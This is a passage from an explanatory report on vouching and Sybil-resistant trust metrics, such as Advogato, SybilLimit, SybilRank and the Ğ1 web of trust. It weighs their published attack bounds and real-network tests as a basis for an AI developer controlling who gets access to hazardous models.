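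An AI developer is in a better position, because it is a central authority and can ask for passports. Douceur's result is therefore a reason to check members' identities as well as requiring vouches, so that an attacker needs a real person or a convincing forgery for each extra account. Identity checks also make it harder for an expelled member to return under a new name. Where new names are easy to get, members have to distrust every newcomer. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) credits this point to an analysis by Friedman and Resnick.

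Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, rejects the conclusion that a central identity service is necessary, and argues that a good enough metric can limit false accounts without anyone knowing who is behind them. This conflicts with Douceur less than it seems to, because the metric only limits false accounts and depends on seeds that somebody has to choose, which leaves a little central authority in place.

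### Captured endorsers and deceived ones

Earlier work on encryption studied how many members an attacker has to corrupt. To send Jack a private message, you need Jack's public key, a long number that anyone may know. An attacker wants to trick you into using a different key under Jack's name. *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) considers networks whose members sign certificates to prevent this. Members sign one kind of certificate to state that a key belongs to Jack, and another to state that they trust certificates signed by a certain key. The difference is much like the one between vouching that a former student is safe and vouching that the student is a good judge of other people.

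In their model, the arrows of the graph are certificates rather than vouches. A metric scores one target at a time from the position of one starting member, who accepts the target if the score reaches a threshold. The proof depends on the fact that the metric uses only the pattern of arrows and ignores the names attached to the points.

Levien and Aiken distinguish two kinds of attack on a member. In a *node attack*, the attacker can issue any certificate in the member's name. They had stolen keys in mind, but the same mathematics covers collusion, because a member who knowingly joins the plot is just as useful to the attacker. In an *edge attack*, the member stays honest, but the attacker persuades them to trust a hostile key as a certifier. In both cases the attacker can also create new keys and suppress existing certificates.

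Suppose every member has exactly *d* certifiers, with *d* = 3. Lena, an honest virologist, was admitted to the network because Omar, Petra and Quentin vouched for her. An attacker captures those three accounts, withdraws their vouches for Lena, and makes each of them vouch for Max, who doesn't exist. The network now has the same structure as before, with Max in Lena's place, so a metric that uses only that structure must give Max the score it gave Lena. Capturing three accounts is therefore enough to get a fake member past any metric of this kind, and in general capturing *d* accounts is enough.

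The attacker can always find somebody like Lena to replace. If every member accepts at least 99% of good targets, at least one target must be acceptable to at least 99% of members. It would not help much if the developer kept its own records so that nobody could erase Lena's vouches, because a rule that would admit an honest newcomer with those three endorsers must also admit Max.

In an edge attack, the attacker can deceive members but not capture them. The attacker invents three certifiers to replace Omar, Petra and Quentin, deceives the three people who had certified each original into certifying the replacement, and then uses the replacements to certify the false target. That takes nine deceptions, or fewer if some people certified more than one of the originals. Levien and Aiken write the number of deceptions as α*d*², where α is 1 if there is no overlap. They expect α to be close to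 1 in random networks and hope that it exceeds 0.5 in real ones. In their example with *d* = 3, α is 0.888, so the attacker needs eight deceptions. With ten certifiers per key and α at 0.5, the attacker must capture 10 members or deceive 50.

They compared several metrics by this standard. With three certifiers per member and no overlap, the attacker needs the following:

| Metric | Members to capture | Members to deceive | False certificates to obtain by deception |
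|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain from the starting member | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maurer's metric, in simplified form | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reiter and Stubblebine's count of separate chains | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum flow, tuned against capture | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum flow, tuned against deception | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Best that any metric could do | 3 | 9 | 9 |

A rule based on the shortest chain fails as soon as one member on a short chain is corrupt. Maurer's metric uses the probability that each certificate is reliable to compute the chance that at least one chain is reliable throughout. It can give a high score to a target with three chains even if all three run through the same person, so an attacker needs to corrupt only that person. Reiter and Stubblebine avoid this by counting only chains with no intermediate member in common.

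The maximum-flow metrics treat certificates as pipes and measure how much can flow from the starting member to the target through members with limited capacity. If most members can carry one third of a unit and acceptance requires a full unit, an attacker who captures two of them can send only two thirds of a unit to a false target. Members next to the starting member may need more capacity. If the starting member has certified only two people, for example, each must be able to carry half a unit, or the starting member could never accept anyone. In Levien and Aiken's example of this kind, an attacker who captures two members succeeds only if they are the two next to the starting member. If every member had a capacity of one half, most pairs would be enough.

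Levien and Aiken's guarantee for fewer than *d* captures is an average over all starting members. If an attacker captures *l* of *n* members, at most a fraction *ld*/*n* of the starting members will accept a false target. With two captures in a network of 1,000 and *d* = 3, that is six members. This average is reassuring when every member decides separately whom to trust, but it is of little use to a developer, which is a single starting point that attackers can locate. Levien and Aiken also show that a starting member who has certified at least *d* others never accepts a false target after fewer than *d* captures. A developer with thirty seeds easily meets this condition.

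The figure of nine deceptions is too optimistic for access to hazardous models. In the encryption setting, it is reasonable to assume that a careful certifier won't certify the false target, because the certifier can call Jack and read the key aloud, but a phone call can't establish that an applicant has no harmful plans. An attacker can get three vouches by befriending and deceiving three members, without inventing intermediate certifiers. Requiring three vouches can therefore stop an attacker who deceives or captures two endorsers, but not one who deceives or captures three. The figure of nine applies only if the final endorsers check something that a patient liar can't fake.

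The number of endorsers may be a poor measure of the effort needed to obtain their endorsements. If Omar, Petra and Quentin work in the same laboratory, the graph would show three endorsers even though one persuasive visitor might win over all of them in an afternoon, or one supervisor might ask all three to sign.

Protection also burdens honest applicants. Levien and Aiken observe that good metrics do little more than count the target's certifiers, so resisting *d* captures requires every legitimate member to find *d* endorsers. In the PGP email-encryption network of the time, about 35% of the keys in the well-connected part had only one certifier, so users had to reject much of the network or accept that one stolen key could fool them.

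### The cost of a second hostile account

The proof concerns a single false target, but an attacker who has captured three endorsers can use them again. In *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models*, Twigg and Dimmock measure the number of captured members per false account admitted. In the worst case for the defender, the same three endorsers admit 30 false accounts, which lowers that number from three to a tenth. They report that maximum flow is optimal against one false target, but that nobody had proved the same for several.

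They also point out that reusing endorsers changes the shape of the graph, so a rule might detect it. For example, three people suddenly vouching for the same 30 strangers would look odd. But a metric that assesses each applicant separately can't use this clue, because Max's admission doesn't affect the next applicant's score. Levien calls such metrics *scalar* and instead proposes *group* metrics, which decide on everyone at once and make applicants share a limited supply of trust.

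### The Advogato metric

Levien built a group metric into Advogato, a website for free-software developers that launched in November 1999. By his account, the site attracted very little spam. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) describes the algorithm in detail. It is easiest to follow if you imagine trust as tokens.

Every member has a capacity, which is the largest number of tokens they can receive. It shrinks with the member's distance from the seed, measured in vouches. On Advogato, it was 800 for the seed, 200 for people one or two steps away, 50 at three steps, and less beyond that. The seed starts with its full capacity of tokens. Anyone who receives tokens keeps one and can pass the others to people they have vouched for. The algorithm distributes the tokens so that as many people as possible hold one, and admits those people.

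In the formal version, each member becomes two points, an entrance and an exit. One unit can flow from the entrance to a common drain, and the member is admitted if it does. If the member's capacity is *c*, up to *c* − 1 further units can flow from the entrance to the exit. Each vouch lets any amount flow from the endorser's exit to the applicant's entrance. Finding the best distribution is then a standard maximum-flow problem, which computers solve quickly.

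Advogato ran the calculation separately for the ranks of Apprentice, Journeyer and Master, each time ignoring vouches for lower ranks. A developer could do the same for access tiers, so that a vouch for defensive security work would not count toward the tier for writing exploits.

In an example network of ten researchers, Ada is the seed. Her capacity is 12, and the other researchers have a capacity of 4 at one step from her, 2 at two steps and 1 at three steps.

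| Researcher | Steps from Ada | Capacity | Tokens they can pass on | Vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 12 | 11 | Ben, Cleo, Dev |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 3 | Eva, Finn |
| Cleo | 1 | 4 | 3 | Finn, Gita |
| Dev | 1 | 4 | 3 | Hugo, Ines |
| Eva | 2 | 2 | 1 | Jon |
| Finn | 2 | 2 | 1 | Nobody |
| Gita | 2 | 2 | 1 | Jon |
| Hugo | 2 | 2 | 1 | Nobody |
| Ines | 2 | 2 | 1 | Nobody |
| Jon | 3 | 1 | 0 | Nobody |

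Ada keeps one token and gives four to Ben, two to Cleo and three to Dev. Ben keeps one, gives one to Finn and two to Eva, who passes one of hers to Jon. Cleo keeps one and gives one to Gita. Dev keeps one and gives one each to Hugo and Ines. All ten researchers now hold a token, and two of Ada's twelve are left over.

An attacker, Mallory, now sets up a thousand Sybil accounts and looks for somebody to deceive. If Jon vouches for Mallory, nothing happens, because Jon has no token to pass on. If Gita vouches for Mallory, Cleo can give Gita an extra token from Ada's spare supply, Gita can pass it on, and Mallory gets in. But Mallory is three steps from the seed and has a capacity of 1, so the thousand Sybil accounts get nothing. Even if Gita vouched for fifty of them directly, there would still be only one token to share.

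An attacker gains more by deceiving Dev. Suppose Dev vouches for Mallory and two of the Sybil accounts. Five accounts are now competing for the three tokens Dev can pass on, and if the algorithm breaks the tie the wrong way, all three go to hostile accounts. Hugo and Ines then lose their access, although nobody has withdrawn a vouch for either. Levien accepts this as a necessary drawback of the method. A new vouch never reduces the total number admitted, but it can change who is admitted. That may be tolerable for a site where people post articles, but a laboratory halfway through a project would find it hard to accept, and the developer would have to explain a false refusal that the researcher had done nothing to cause.

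In general, the number of hostile accounts admitted can't exceed the sum of (*c* − 1) over all confused members. The limit is 0 for Jon, 1 for Gita and 3 for Dev, so it is 4 if Mallory deceives both Gita and Dev.

We can see why by drawing a line around all the honest members, including the confused ones, with the hostile accounts outside. Every token starts inside the line, with Ada. A token can cross only along an attack edge, which is a vouch from somebody inside to somebody outside. The confused member who gave that vouch keeps one token, so at most *c* − 1 can cross through them. Each hostile account needs its own token to be admitted. Even if Mallory adds a million vouches between Sybil accounts, no more tokens cross, because those vouches all lie outside the line.

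Mathematicians call such a line a *cut*, and the smallest total capacity of any cut equals the maximum flow. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for marketplaces of AI agents, still uses this argument. It draws the line next to the buyer, so no unfamiliar seller can score higher than the total value of the buyer's own dealings with sellers it already knows.

The limit offers less protection as the network grows. Each member holds a token, so the seeds must start with at least as many tokens as there are members. To admit 5,000 researchers from thirty seeds, a developer would have to give the seeds an average capacity of about 167 tokens. One deceived seed could let in as many as 166 hostile accounts. Smaller capacities would reduce the damage but would also exclude honest researchers further from the seeds.

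### Ruderman's attack

The proof uses the capacities that exist after the attack has begun. Ruderman noticed that an attacker can change these capacities, because they depend on distance from the seed, which a new vouch can shorten.

This is possible even among the ten researchers. Suppose Mallory deceives Dev and Jon, whose original capacities of 4 and 1 imply a limit of three hostile accounts. Mallory then persuades Dev to vouch for Jon as well. Jon is now two steps from Ada instead of three, so Jon's capacity rises from 1 to 2. Eva and Gita have already vouched for Jon and can each supply a token. Jon keeps one and passes the other to a hostile account. Dev's three spare tokens can go to three more, which brings the total to four, one above the original limit.

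Ruderman's own, much larger example uses capacities that fall from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1 at successive distances, and assumes that the cost of deceiving a member equals their capacity. The attacker spends 400 on one member of capacity 400, and another 400 on 400 members of capacity 1. Under the original capacities, this should gain at most 399 hostile accounts. But the member of capacity 400 vouches for one of the attacker's accounts, which vouches for all 400 members of capacity 1. They are now two steps beyond the first member, which raises their capacity to 25 each and the limit to 399 + 400 × 24, or 9,999.

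If the attacker could spend twice as much, on one member of capacity 800 and 800 members of capacity 1, each of those 800 would rise to a capacity of 50, and the limit would rise to 39,999. Doubling the spending roughly quadruples the limit, so the limit grows with the square of the spending.

The new limit is 9,999, but the algorithm could admit far fewer accounts than that. The expensive member can still pass on only 399 tokens. Any other tokens would have to reach the cheap members through honest endorsers, as Jon's did through Eva and Gita, and few networks would have thousands of spare tokens in the right places. Still, a limit that the attacker can raise gives a developer little guarantee.

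Ruderman also described the attack in a blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*. A reader, Matt Brubeck, objected that it assumed the attacker had too much power over the confused members. Mallory can make Mallory's own accounts seem trustworthy by controlling how they behave, but has no such control over what Dev thinks of Jon. Brubeck argued that Levien's proof holds if confused members vouch only for hostile accounts.

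Ruderman replied that the attacker can go through a hostile account, so that Dev vouches for Mallory and Mallory vouches for Jon. Ruderman estimated that this detour requires at most four times the resources of the direct attack. Brubeck agreed that it worked.

In the ten-person network, the detour achieves nothing because Jon is still three steps from Ada. The attack is dangerous in deep networks, where members far from the seeds are easy to deceive and can move much closer. A developer could block it by fixing members' capacities when they join and raising them only after a review. Reviews would take some staff time, and good researchers would have little power to vouch until someone reviewed them.

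Ruderman has another objection that no adjustment of this kind removes. One can infer something about an attacker's budget from the Advogato limit only if members with larger capacities are proportionately harder to deceive. There is little reason to think somebody four steps from the seed is four times harder to trick than somebody five steps away. A developer's seeds would probably be well-known scientists, who get many requests for favours and may look at each one only briefly.

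Ruderman prefers PageRank, the method Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Applied to vouches, it uses a random walk that starts at a seed, follows vouches from member to member, and stops at each member with a fixed probability *p*. A member's score is the chance that the walk ends there. The walk can reach hostile accounts only through a confused member, and nothing the attacker does beyond that point changes the chance of getting there. The hostile accounts' total score therefore can't exceed (1/*p* − 1) times the score the confused members had before the attack. With *p* at 0.15, the value Levien quotes from the original PageRank work, the multiplier is about 5.7.

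This limit uses scores from before the attack, so Ruderman's trick doesn't affect it. But a developer still has to use the PageRank scores to decide whom to admit. If hostile accounts together hold 5% of the total score and the threshold for access is 0.01%, up to 500 of them could qualify.

### Why some members must count for more

All these metrics give special weight to the seeds. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no *symmetric* rule can resist Sybil accounts. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the members leaves the reputations unchanged, as Traupman (2007) puts it in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*. Many people would find such a rule fairer because it treats all members alike and lets reputations emerge from the whole pattern of vouches.

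Ruderman argues that a vouching network needs a seed because, without one, an attacker can gain reputation by copying the network. The attacker creates one fake account for each real member and reproduces every vouch between them, which requires no vouch from an honest member. A symmetric rule must then give each fake account the same reputation as the member it copies, even if that member is the most respected scientist in the network. A seed prevents this because it is among the real members, and no chain of vouches leads from it to the fake accounts.

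Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric rules do resist Sybil accounts, and set out conditions for rules based on chains and flows from a fixed starting member. Maximum flow is one such rule. Suppose honest members have vouched for Mallory but not for any of Mallory's Sybil accounts. Any flow that reaches a Sybil account must then have passed through Mallory, so no Sybil account can score higher than Mallory. Vouches from the Sybil accounts don't raise Mallory's score, because they can only send back flow that Mallory supplied.

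This is a weaker guarantee than the name "Sybil-proof" suggests. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that the guarantee compares each Sybil account with the attacker and ignores their total. Under maximum flow, a thousand Sybil accounts can each have a positive score, because each score is calculated separately. If Mallory's score is high enough for access and the Sybil accounts match it, they all get access. To limit how many do, the developer needs both a fixed starting point and a shared supply like Advogato's tokens.

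Relying on seeds makes them worth corrupting. Traupman simulated attacks on EigenTrust, a reputation system based on PageRank, in ten runs with ten attackers each. An attacker with 50 Sybil accounts could more than double their own reputation. Sybil accounts that seed members created to cheat for them had, on average, nine times the reputation of those created by other members. Traupman would let each user choose a personal starting point, which suits a marketplace. A developer controlling access to a model can't let applicants choose, but it could divide its seeds into separate groups and require each applicant to be accepted by at least two groups, so that one corrupt seed would not be enough to get an applicant in.

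### When one hostile account is too many

Limits on the number of hostile accounts are most useful where a few such accounts can do little harm. Levien proposed using the metric for a directory of encryption keys, in which ten or twenty servers would answer each query and the majority answer would win. A few hostile servers would be outvoted, although an attacker could probably still take over one chosen name with little effort. With a hazardous model, a single admitted user can ask for a working exploit and run it without anyone else's agreement, and Levien states that the group metric can't keep individual hostile accounts out.

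*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* later gave a different kind of guarantee, which limits the damage each malicious user can do regardless of how many users there are. It applies to people who deal with one another repeatedly. The worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of dealings, so the average loss per dealing falls over time. This is valuable when a typical loss is an unreturned favour, but a low average over later dealings does not make up for a first loss that is an epidemic.

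A developer could reduce the Advogato limit, the sum of (*c* − 1), to zero only by giving every member who might be deceived a capacity of 1, which would prevent them from bringing anybody in. Only the seeds could then vouch, provided the developer is certain of them; otherwise nobody could, and the network would become a closed list like Project Glasswing. Ruderman mentions this extreme case, a metric that accepts only the seeds, as perfectly resistant to attack but useless, because every member then has to be chosen as a seed. A developer may still want such a list for the most dangerous capabilities.

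A less drastic choice is to let each member bring in at most one person. The number of hostile accounts then can't exceed the number of confused members, so if attackers deceive five of 500 members, they gain at most five accounts. That would be an excellent result for a discussion site, but five attackers with access to a model that designs viruses could cause a disaster.

Levien and Aiken assume that a metric should accept most good applicants. This makes sense for email, where wrongly rejecting a key means that a message fails or goes out unprotected. They acknowledge that high-security applications may instead want "a very restricted 'guest list'". The upper access tiers for security and biology are much closer to this second case.

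A developer that can refuse many good applicants has more options. Levien and Aiken argue that capping the length of chains doesn't improve a metric that has to accept nearly everyone, but they allow that it may help one that accepts only some. The developer could also demand more endorsers. Neither measure prevents the basic attack, which requires only one widely accepted target to imitate. If even one person can get onto a guest list through three vouches alone, an attacker who captures those three endorsers can get someone else on it the same way.

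However, the proof covers only rules based on the pattern of vouches, and a developer can use much more information. Max may have Lena's three endorsers, but he doesn't have her passport, her ten years of publications or her record of working with dangerous samples. An attacker who has captured the endorsers would still have to forge these or recruit a real virologist. The theorems don't measure that extra difficulty, and there may be none for a hostile insider, whose passport and publications are genuine.

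## Tests of vouching rules on real social networks

The theorems limit the damage from each attack edge or confused member. They don't show how many attack edges an attacker can get, or whether honest people know one another in the pattern that a rule requires. Researchers have tested both questions on real networks, mostly of online friendships or co-authored papers. People form those ties for reasons other than vouching, so the results apply only partly to vouching networks. The closest thing to a working vouching network in these studies is the Ğ1, a small digital currency whose members admit one another.

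### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed using the shape of a social network to limit false (Sybil) accounts. An attacker can't link a false account to an honest person without that person's agreement, so honest people should form one well-connected region with only a few ties to the false accounts.

Random walks like those in PageRank use this bottleneck. Each walk moves from acquaintance to acquaintance for a set number of steps. In a *fast-mixing* network, a walk's position hardly depends on where it started after only a few steps. Short walks from honest members rarely reach the Sybil accounts, because few ties lead there. If a network of *n* members has *g* attack edges, a walk of *l* steps from a random honest member has at most a *gl*/*n* chance of crossing one. With 100 attack edges and 100,000 members, a 15-step walk has at most a 1.5%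 chance.

Two years later, *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) improved the method. Suppose Vera is deciding whether to accept Sam. Both send out many short walks and note the last tie that each walk crosses. Sam registers his name at each of his last ties, and Vera accepts him if any of her walks ended on a tie where he is registered. In a test on a network of co-authors with 625,932 ties, each person sent 3,000 walks. With those numbers, two honest people should have about seven matches on average, so they would very rarely have none.

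Sybil accounts are less likely to get a match. In each round of walks, every member forwards all walks arriving from one acquaintance to the same next acquaintance. Walks that enter through the same attack edge therefore merge into one path, and each final tie holds only one name per round. This limits how many names the attacker can register among honest members, however many Sybil accounts there are. Some of Vera's walks may enter the Sybil region, so she also limits how many people she accepts through any one final tie.

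SybilLimit's guarantee assumes that the honest region is fast mixing and that *g* is small compared with *n*/log *n*. With high probability, nearly every honest member will then accept nearly all the other honest members and, for each attack edge, a number of Sybil accounts that grows no faster than log *n*. In a simulated network of a million people, SybilLimit accepted about 10 Sybil accounts per attack edge, compared with nearly 2,000 for SybilGuard.

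Yu and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on mixing can do much better. A few Sybil accounts behind one attack edge look just like a few real friends with one outside contact. Like Advogato's metric, such a rule can't keep out individual hostile accounts.

They then simulated attacks on two online social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and on DBLP, a database of computer science papers, treating co-authors as acquaintances. SybilLimit accepted about 10 Sybil accounts per attack edge on the first two networks and about 20 on DBLP. The DBLP network had 106,002 people, so about 5,000 attack edges were enough to get as many Sybil accounts accepted as there were honest members.

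The rate was still between 10 and 20 in samples of only 100 people. An early vouching network might be about that size, in which case five to ten attack edges could let in as many hostile accounts as there are honest researchers.

### Clusters among researchers

The DBLP test is the most relevant to scientists, but it probably makes SybilLimit look better than it is. Before running their tests, Yu and colleagues removed people with fewer than five ties. They reported how many Sybil accounts got in, but not how many honest people the rule refused. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim made both criticisms in 2010 in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*. Their DBLP network had 614,981 people with an average of fewer than four co-authors each, so a cut-off of five would probably remove most of them. Many would be junior researchers, who have had little time to gain co-authors.

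Mohaisen and colleagues also measured how many steps the walks need before the distribution of their end points comes within 0.1 of its final form, on a scale from 0 to 1. From the worst-placed starting member, walks needed 200 to 400 steps in physics co-authorship networks and at least 100 in DBLP, whereas SybilLimit's DBLP test used 15. Walks from most physicists needed fewer steps, but still more than SybilLimit allows.

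Longer walks would reach more of the honest researchers on the fringes of the network, but they would also be more likely to cross an attack edge. In the example with 100 attack edges and 100,000 members, lengthening the walk from 15 steps to 300 raises the upper limit on that chance from 1.5% to 30%.

Walks take so long to spread because researchers form clusters. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two related rules, and found that all four favour accounts in the tightly knit community around the trusted member. Ordinary software for finding communities gave comparable results. The rules thus measure closeness to the trusted member's community, which is good evidence of honesty only if all the honest people belong to it.

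In one experiment, Viswanath and colleagues built a network of 512 honest accounts in two halves. They gradually replaced ties between the halves with ties inside them, until only five joined the two. They also attached 256 Sybil accounts to random honest members through 40 ties. They scored each rule by the chance that it ranks a random honest account above a random Sybil account, so a perfect rule scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. As the halves separated, every rule's score fell close to 0.5. By the end, the trusted member's half had about twenty ties to the Sybil accounts but only five to the other honest half, so the honest accounts in that other half looked more suspicious than the Sybils.

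The rules also performed worse on more clustered networks when tested on eight real ones, with a correlation of −0.81. The three physics co-authorship networks were among the four most clustered, and the network of relativity researchers was the most clustered of all. Advogato, the free-software site, was the second least clustered.

However, the simulated attacks were severe. For the 4,158 relativity researchers, the design implies about 670 attack edges, far more than most attackers could expect to get from careful endorsers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules resist a small attack. The risk of false refusals doesn't depend on the attack, because honest people far from the seed's circle rank low even without one.

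Attackers can also choose whom to befriend. On a Facebook network of 514 graduate students at Rice University, Viswanath and colleagues kept the number of attack edges fixed but moved them closer to the trusted member. The scores fell well below 0.5, meaning the rules usually ranked Sybil accounts above honest students.

Scientists who need access to a restricted biology model will cluster by field and country. If the developer's thirty seeds are all influenza researchers in Britain and the United States, a rule of this kind would give a low rank to a parasitologist in Ghana and a high rank to an impostor who had befriended two of the seeds' colleagues. Viswanath and colleagues suggest giving the rule more information, such as a known honest account in every community. To do this, the developer would need to choose seeds in each field and region, including places where its staff know nobody.

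### Fake accounts on Tuenti and Renren

The Spanish social network Tuenti tried this approach on its 11.3 million accounts. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes SybilRank, the ranking system Tuenti used. The researchers used software to find the network's communities, then inspected about 100 accounts spread among them and used the genuine ones as seeds.

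SybilRank gives the seeds a fixed amount of trust. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The process stops before much trust has crossed the attack edges. SybilRank then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends. In a small example with five real accounts and four fake ones, the fakes hold 98 of 648 units of trust after four rounds. If the process continues until the amounts settle, they hold more than a third.

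On Tuenti, Cao and colleagues inspected samples from the bottom of SybilRank's ranking. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user complaints. Above those accounts, the share of fakes fell quickly to about 50% and then to 10%, because fakes that had befriended many real people ranked higher. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share SybilRank missed.

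The 90% figure implies that about 20,000 of those 200,000 accounts belonged to real people. This was acceptable because human inspectors used SybilRank only to decide which accounts to check. If a developer used such a ranking to refuse people automatically, each of those errors would wrongly refuse a real person.

Cao and colleagues also put off assessing very recent accounts, because genuine newcomers have few friends on the site. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes difficulty with new accounts as a general weakness of methods that depend on the pattern of ties. A vouching network can't put off assessing newcomers, because every applicant is new to it. It could use ties formed elsewhere, such as joint papers, but a first-year doctoral student may have none.

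A later system at Tuenti, *Integro*, predicts which real users are likely to befriend fake accounts and gives their ties less weight. It ranked accounts significantly better than SybilRank. A developer could similarly discount vouches from members who are easy to fool, but it would need a record of past mistakes to identify them.

Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, violated the assumption behind all these methods that attack edges are scarce. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts that the company had caught. About 80% had no tie to any other fake, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as over 70%. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 ties among themselves and 9.8 million to other users, or about 155 outside ties per fake. Every connected group of fakes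 had more ties to outsiders than among its own members, so there was no bottleneck for a random walk to detect.

Renren's users were somewhat selective, accepting only 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% from genuine users. But the fakes sent many requests and targeted popular users, who are more likely to accept strangers. Users could accept a request with one click and faced no penalty if the stranger turned out to be a spammer. A vouch that puts the endorser's own access at risk should be harder to get, but we can't tell from the Renren data how much harder.

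Yang and colleagues had more success detecting fake accounts by their behaviour. Their simplest detector used how often an account sent friend requests, how many of those requests people accepted, and whether the account's friends knew one another. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, it caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users.

The detector worked partly because Renren kept a record of declined requests, which a map of friendships leaves out. A vouching network could also record declined requests. An applicant with two vouches may have asked two colleagues or twenty, and a developer that sees only the vouches can't tell which. Attackers could avoid leaving such a record by asking people in person whether they would vouch before making a formal request.

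Cao and colleagues suggest that the results from the two sites differ partly because Tuenti admitted people only by invitation. Even a fake account there began with a tie to its inviter, and many fakes had dense ties to one another. A vouching network also works by invitation, so an attacker who wanted hundreds of accounts might leave a similar pattern. But if the attacker needed only one account, it would look more like a typical Renren fake, with several ties to honest people and no dense ties to other fakes.

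### The Ğ1 currency

Members of the Ğ1, a currency that runs on software called Duniter, certify one another. They have a financial reason to cheat, because the currency creates new money every day and gives each member an equal share, so a person with two accounts receives twice as much. Duniter's *Deep-dive into the Web of Trust* explains that the designers rejected state identity documents because they wanted to stay independent of governments and admit people without papers. The currency's licence allows members to certify only people they know well enough, and the software enforces the other rules.

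| Rule | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Certifications needed to be a member | 5 | Makes an attacker find more accomplices |
| Certifications one member can have in force | 100 | Limits how many people one member can bring in |
| Wait between giving two certifications | 5 days | Gives others time to notice a false group |
| Longest chain from at least 80% of well-connected members | 5 steps | Limits how far a false group can extend |
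| Expiry | 2 years for a certification, 1 year for a membership | Removes dead, inactive and rogue members |

Under the distance rule, a member is well connected if they have given and received enough certifications. The threshold rises slowly as membership grows, and at 8,449 members it is seven given and seven received. Duniter's *Web of trust*, a newer description, gives the maximum chain length as six steps instead of five.

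The Ğ1 began in March 2017 with 59 members. By September 2023 it had 8,449 members and 98,756 active certifications, or nearly 12 per member. Thousands of people were therefore willing to certify others and renew their own membership every year, without a central office checking them. The membership total doesn't measure how well they judged, because it would include any undetected duplicate accounts.

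Duniter's designers intend its rules to stop only attacks big enough to damage the currency. They leave it to the community to deal with small groups who cheat for personal gain.

*Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (Isenmann, 2025) calculates that, in the worst case, a group of attackers could create about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> false members under these rules, more than twice the number of people on Earth.

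The number is so large because false members can certify more false members. Each new one needs five certifications, but only one has to come from the attackers, and the other four can come from the false members created just before. Each false member uses four of its 100 certifications this way and has 96 left to start the next layer. The attackers can create a few hundred false members in the first layer, and each further layer is about 96 times as large as the one before. The distance rule allows at most five layers, which bring the total to tens of billions.

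Attackers can add all five layers of false members only if every well-connected member has personally certified every attacker. Real attackers would be several steps away from most of these members, which uses up most of the permitted distance before the first false member joins. Attackers who are already four steps from too many well-connected members can add only one layer.

To get a more realistic figure, Isenmann simulated attacks on the Ğ1 network of April 2020, which had 2,590 members, by 100,000 random groups of five. The attackers jointly certified as many false members as they could, and then each group of five false members did the same. A typical group created about 100 false members, and a few groups reached about 1,500. Since no attacker can give more than 100 certifications, the typical attack seems to have stopped after roughly one layer of false members.

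A real attack could exceed these smaller figures. Isenmann calls the simulated attack inefficient, and a better plan might produce more false members from the same five people. The groups were also chosen at random, whereas real attackers could spend a year getting certifications from well-connected members before they began.

The model also leaves out the waiting time, which would slow any attack. Five attackers who certify each false member together can add only one every five days, so the first ninety would take about fifteen months. Isenmann leaves out expiry and removal too, and thinks removal might help the attackers. If they create enough well-connected false members, honest people could fail the distance rule and lose their membership.

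Even the typical result would protect a hazardous model poorly, since five dishonest members out of 2,590 could bring in about 100 false members. Isenmann points out that the rules give no way to distinguish five attackers from five honest people introducing their friends, so any group of five must be able to bring in some newcomers. An AI developer could make such an attack harder by also checking identities.

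A developer could also set a much lower cap. If every applicant needs five vouches but each member can give only two, each admission uses up five vouches and adds two. Five attackers would start with ten vouches and could admit only two false members. Honest members would run short as well. Thirty seeds would start with sixty vouches and could admit 19 people before the network stopped growing. The developer would then have to grant more vouches, and could give them first to members whose earlier choices had turned out well.

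## The record of PGP, Debian and Advogato

The Ğ1's web of trust is younger than those of PGP, Debian and Advogato. Users of PGP, the email-encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, have certified one another's keys for more than thirty years. Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, has relied on those certificates in admitting developers since the 1990s. Advogato, the free-software website, began using vouches in 1999 to decide who could post. These communities had to work with endorsers who were tired, busy or far from anyone who needed them, conditions that simulations usually leave out.

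### What a PGP signature asserts

Every PGP key has a label, usually a name and an email address. A user who has checked a key can sign it, and these signatures are the kind of certificate that Levien and Aiken studied. According to a guide quoted in *Social Implications of Keysigning*, people sign to confirm that a key and its label belong to whoever appears to own them. The signer isn't confirming that the owner is honest or competent, so a signature is closer to an identity check by a peer than to a vouch.

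Signers also decide how hard to check. Debian's guide *Keysigning* asks them to be convinced of the key owner's identity but lets them choose what evidence to accept. PGP lets signers mark a signature with a level of certainty, but *New Key Signing Policy* (2021) points out that the specification doesn't define the levels precisely. One person might use the highest level after looking closely at a passport, and another after ten years of friendship. An AI developer that collected vouches would have the same problem unless it asked every endorser the same questions.

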